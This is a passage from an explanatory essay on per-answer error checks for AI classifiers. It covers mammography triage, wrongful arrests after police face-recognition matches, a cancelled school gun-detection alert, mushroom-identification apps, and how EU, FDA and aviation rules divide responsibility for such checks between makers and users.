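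In MASAI, at least one expert still read every woman's mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, on Norwegian mammograms, the older version of a commercial model gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, between 6% and 13% of these cancers would have been missed. MASAI is good evidence for using a score to decide which mammograms a second expert should read, but not for letting a nurse send low-scoring patients home without any expert reading theirs.

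### Match scores that police could ignore

Police face recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database, gives each face in the database a similarity score and usually returns a ranked list. POGO's *About-Face* distinguishes lists with a minimum score, which can be short or empty, from unrestricted lists, which show the best matches however low their scores are. Like softmax, an unrestricted list has no option for "none of these", so it names someone even if the culprit is not in the database.

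A minimum confidence score would be a simple built-in check, but Amazon left the choice of threshold to users of its facial recognition service, Rekognition. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and got false matches for 28 members. Wood (2018) replied for Amazon in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* that the default threshold of 80% suited general uses, but that law enforcement should use 99%. Gizmodo reported that Amazon also told police to treat a match as only one element of an investigation.

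The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, did not follow this advice. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson said, according to Business Insider. More than 150 of its officers made over 1,000 searches in one year, some using sketches of suspects, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. The office credited the software with dozens of arrests.

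Even a 99% threshold would not mean that 99% of matches are right, because each search compares so many faces. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of 25,000 faces would produce at least one false match about 22% of the time ($1 - 0.99999^{25{,}000}$).

Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation of eight wrongful arrests that followed face recognition matches. Some officers called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" or wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified the culprit. Police did not check alibis in six of the eight cases and failed to collect key evidence in five. In one case they ignored DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else.

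The officers had a good fallback in ordinary police work. An alibi or a fingerprint does not depend on how a face looks, so it can expose an error that the software cannot. A witness is a weaker check, because the software picks people who resemble the culprit and a witness may well pick the same person. In St. Louis, a detective also steered the witness who identified Christopher Gatlin, and later admitted in court that this was improper. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. The software provider and the police department both had written rules that a match was not probable cause for an arrest (Techdirt, *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases*), but nothing in the software enforced them.

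Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* blames the arrests on automation bias and careless police work. This fairly describes the eight cases, although eight cases are little evidence of how often officers are misled. But a maker who knows that users tend to trust a match can expect a written warning to fail sometimes. The maker could at least leave out faces that score below the threshold, though a false match with a high score would still get through.

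### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, police pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, and handcuffed him outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A gun-detection system called Omnilert had flagged his bag of crisps as a possible weapon. The system analyses images from about 7,000 school cameras.

The check was a human review. As East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* describes it, trained staff in the school system's safety department look at each image and either validate or cancel the alert. They notify the police only if they validate it. The Baltimore Banner published the school system's timeline for that evening:

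| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers recognised the error within two minutes. But Omnilert had also sent the alert to staff in the school building, for their information, and the principal passed the alert on 11 minutes after the cancellation. By the time police reached the school, the report described a person with a weapon. Either the cancellation had not reached the officers, or it had not changed what they expected to find.

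School officials and the company said the technology had worked as intended. The school system responded by reminding staff of the procedure during annual training and telling principals to contact a senior safety official if they had concerns. The county police said they would remind school officers of the procedure for calls after hours. These measures still rely on people remembering what to do when they believe a student has a gun. A safer design would send alerts to the building only after review, or replace the alert on every screen with the cancellation. Waiting for review would delay a warning about a real gun by a minute or two, which is a serious drawback, so replacing canceled alerts may be better.

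More false alerts would make the reviewers' job harder. If each of the 7,000 cameras produced one false alert a year, the reviewers would see about 19 a day. Because real guns are rare, reviewers could develop alarm fatigue and cancel alerts too quickly.

### A forager who can ask again

Someone who uses an app to identify mushrooms has no reviewer and no specialist to take over doubtful cases. They can safely throw the mushroom away and lose only a meal, but the app cannot make them do it.

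The forager can also keep photographing a mushroom until the app answers "edible". Suppose the app mistakes a death cap for an edible species in 5% of photographs. If the errors were independent, a forager who took three photographs of a death cap would get at least one "edible" answer 14% of the time ($1 - 0.95^3$). Because the photographs show the same mushroom, the errors would probably overlap, and the true figure would be somewhat lower.

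IDx-DR allows repeated attempts too, but its check rejects photographs before the classifier gives a result. The operator can retry to get a sharper image but cannot keep retrying until the result is healthy. A mushroom identification app could offer some of the same protection by combining all photographs of a mushroom into a single answer and keeping any warning on the screen, although a forager could still start again or open a different app.

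### Who takes over the doubtful cases

IDx-DR's operators had no verdict to act on after a rejection, but police could make an arrest on a match that the written rules called insufficient. In Baltimore County, reviewers could cancel an alert but could not stop someone else from acting on it. The usefulness of a rejection that users cannot override depends on the fallback, however. In Thailand, a rejection initially meant a journey that some patients could hardly afford. The check became more useful when specialists began to review the rejected images remotely.

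These comparisons are loose, because the eye-screening and mammography programmes also had research budgets and close supervision. None of the cases tested a monitor like SelfChecker, which estimates whether a particular verdict is wrong. IDx-DR checks the quality of the photograph, and the MASAI score estimates the risk of cancer. The eye-screening results support rejecting bad photographs, but they do not show that a clinic could catch most of the nurse's 80 errors.

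Someone must also make sure that referred patients see the ophthalmologist. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The nurse's check withholds the classifier's verdicts on 30 people whose disease the classifier missed. If only half of them go to the ophthalmologist, 15 will still go undiagnosed, unless the clinic assigns someone to call them.

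## Who is obliged to provide the check

A clinic can find someone to call its patients, but it cannot build most of the checks itself. Makers, buyers and regulators disagree about who should build them. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule requiring classifiers to assess the reliability of each answer.

### Why the buyer depends on the maker

A hospital usually buys a finished product that displays a classification and little else. Without the outputs of the inner layers, the hospital cannot run SelfChecker, and without the training images, it cannot compare a new photograph's features with theirs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* explains that monitors for learned components are also learned, from the patterns that occurred in training.

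A purchase contract could solve part of this problem, for example by requiring the product to display its scores, but it would not give the hospital enough known errors to learn from. Suppose a check needs 1,000 examples of wrong verdicts. If the classifier is wrong 8% of the time, specialists would have to grade about 12,500 photographs to find them. A maker supplying 50 clinics would need only 250 graded photographs from each, though every clinic would still have to test the finished check on its own camera.

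Software updates also make it difficult for a hospital to manage the check alone. HMP Global Learning Network's *Accelerating Adoption of Digital Health Technologies by Use of Real-World Evidence* describes an American arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. The maker agrees with the FDA in advance on how it will test certain changes, and can then make them without a new submission. If an update retrains the network, the scores change, and a threshold that the hospital set last year may catch fewer errors. A hospital that adds its own check therefore still needs the maker to announce each update.

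### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 divides obligations between providers and deployers. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system professionally. In the nurse's case, the maker is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

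The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that need an outside assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does, and a list of sensitive uses, such as face recognition. Four articles matter most here:

- **Article 13** requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and the measures for human oversight.
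- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and disregard the output in any particular situation.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

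None of these articles requires a case-by-case check, although one would help a maker comply with Article 14. The maker could print the 92% accuracy figure in the manual, add a paragraph about automation bias and provide a button for overriding the verdict, but without a check the nurse would still not know which verdicts to override.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the implications of the Act's explicit mention of automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but awareness does little to help a nurse who cannot judge the photograph.

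Article 26 may put more pressure on the clinic than Article 14 does on the maker. Someone who cannot read a retina may well lack the competence to oversee a retinal classifier. If so, the clinic needs an ophthalmologist to oversee it, and a check that selects 150 photographs out of 1,000 would make the work manageable. The clinic would then have a legal reason to demand a check that the maker has no explicit duty to supply.

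The Act does regulate individual answers from systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for the police where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A close resemblance could also mislead both reviewers, as it can mislead a witness.

Foragers get the least protection. The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and a mushroom app would probably not count as high-risk, so Articles 13 to 15 would not bind its maker either. Ordinary consumer and product safety law still applies. A separate EU directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. A court might treat the lack of a warning as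 a defect, which would give makers a reason to include a check even without a specific duty.

### When the European duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law in July 2026. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

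| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as face recognition | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | A significant change in their design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems is broad. If a maker sells one unit of a retinal classifier in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This could discourage improvements, because adding a built-in check later might count as a significant change, which would bring the whole product under the Act.

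The amendments also allow the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 13 to 15 for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. It has until August 2, 2027, to specify these cases, so makers of medical devices do not yet know exactly which duties they will have. Another amendment weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

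### American medical devices

For retinal diagnostic software, the device category it created for IDx-DR, the FDA requires makers to provide training in taking good photographs. The labelling must warn about anything that spoils image quality and about using the device to screen for other diseases. These conditions do not require makers to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong.

The FDA has also written broader recommendations for AI devices. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes a move towards transparency and continuous monitoring throughout a product's life. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the AI-specific guidance was still a draft in 2026, and even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

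After release, makers must report malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The American Hospital Association objects in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the reporting form has no place for problems specific to AI, and suggests adding fields for unstable algorithms and for differences between the training data and the patients a device is used on. Better forms would help only when someone has noticed a problem. If the nurse's classifier misses early retinopathy in 40 people who are never examined again, nobody will file a report. With a built-in check, the maker could at least add the share of verdicts withheld at each clinic to its drift monitoring.

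ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has run a voluntary reporting network for medical devices since 1972. It extended the network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Hospitals and clinicians can report wrong outputs and near misses, even if no patient was affected. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a hazard.

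ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample was small, and respondents most often encountered programs that write up consultations, so these figures are weak evidence about classifiers. But if a third of the people responsible for safety cannot tell whether they have seen an error, a reporting network will miss many errors.

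A more systematic effort has only begun. On November 18, 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for hospitals to help measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable. Because so few devices are tested in prospective trials before sale, these measurements could be the first good evidence on many of them. But because they would describe a device's average performance, they could not replace a check at the clinic, even if they showed that one was needed.

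Schabacker also advised hospitals to decide in advance who can override a device, who can suspend it and who can return it to use. He doubted that a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray was a safeguard unless the hospital audited how often reviewers caught serious errors.

### Aircraft and cars

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for a built-in check. It took the idea of an operational design domain from the car industry and applied it to learned components. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that the agency also stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning includes objectives for monitoring whether inputs stay within the specified limits and for indicating how much confidence the output deserves. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, but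 in November 2025 the agency published its first proposal for formal provisions on trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments.

The European Commission must take the AI Act's main duties into account when it writes rules for aircraft and cars, but those duties do not apply to either directly. The European Union extended the Commission's obligation to more parts of aviation law in July 2026. A designer of a landing aid will therefore have to look to aviation rules for any duty to monitor its neural network.

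Industry bodies are also writing standards. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for machine learning in aircraft. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement than a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262, the older standard that Salay and colleagues found hard to apply to machine learning. Carmakers do not have to follow such a document unless a regulation or contract refers to it.

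### Developers or doctors?

The dispute over responsibility became more public in 2026. On August 18, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that generate text or other content. It sets no requirements and poses 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, health care providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by the October 19 deadline.

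Provider groups told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth group, also called for manufacturers to be held accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

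The American Hospital Association had made a similar case in December 2025 about all AI devices. It argued that vendors must answer for the tools they sell, because black boxes make it harder for hospitals to find flaws in them. It wanted standards for what vendors should measure, when a result should trigger further evaluation and what they should tell users. It also said that rural hospitals may lack the staff for continuous monitoring. If buyers are responsible for monitoring, the clinics furthest from an ophthalmologist may be least able to use a screening device safely.

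Manufacturers' trade associations replied that the existing rules are enough. In comments on the FDA's 2025 request for advice on monitoring, summarised in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, they opposed a separate system for AI and pointed out that manufacturers must already collect feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. They are probably right that a new system would duplicate some of this work, but complaints are a poor way to find errors that users cannot see. The FDA could require manufacturers to supply a check without creating a new system, by adding that duty to its existing conditions for a type of device.

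In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include hospitals as well as manufacturers, asked for duties in proportion to risk. It argued that the risk depends partly on whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. By that reasoning, a classifier for nurses should face stricter requirements than the same classifier for ophthalmologists. The Chamber also wanted evaluations to identify where a system is unreliable, and regulators to count the harm from unnecessary referrals as well as from missed ones.

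These comments concern generative AI, which no medical device on the American market yet uses in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. The providers' main argument also applies to classifiers, since the makers of classifiers have the weights, the training data and reports from many customers too. The argument is weaker for testing, because a classifier has a short list of possible answers and a hospital can measure its error rate with a few hundred graded photographs, whereas open-ended text is much harder to mark right or wrong. A buyer can therefore reasonably share the work of testing a classifier, even if it cannot build the check.

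One way to divide the obligation is to require the maker to supply the check and let the clinic choose its threshold. The maker would publish how many errors the check catches and how many correct verdicts it withholds at several thresholds, and the clinic would choose among them based on how many patients its ophthalmologist can see. If the maker chose the threshold and had to pay for each missed disease but not for each withheld verdict, it could protect itself by setting the threshold so high that the check withheld 400 of the nurse's 1,000 verdicts, and the clinic would have to find the extra appointments. If the clinic had to pay for everything, the maker would have little reason to supply a check at all.
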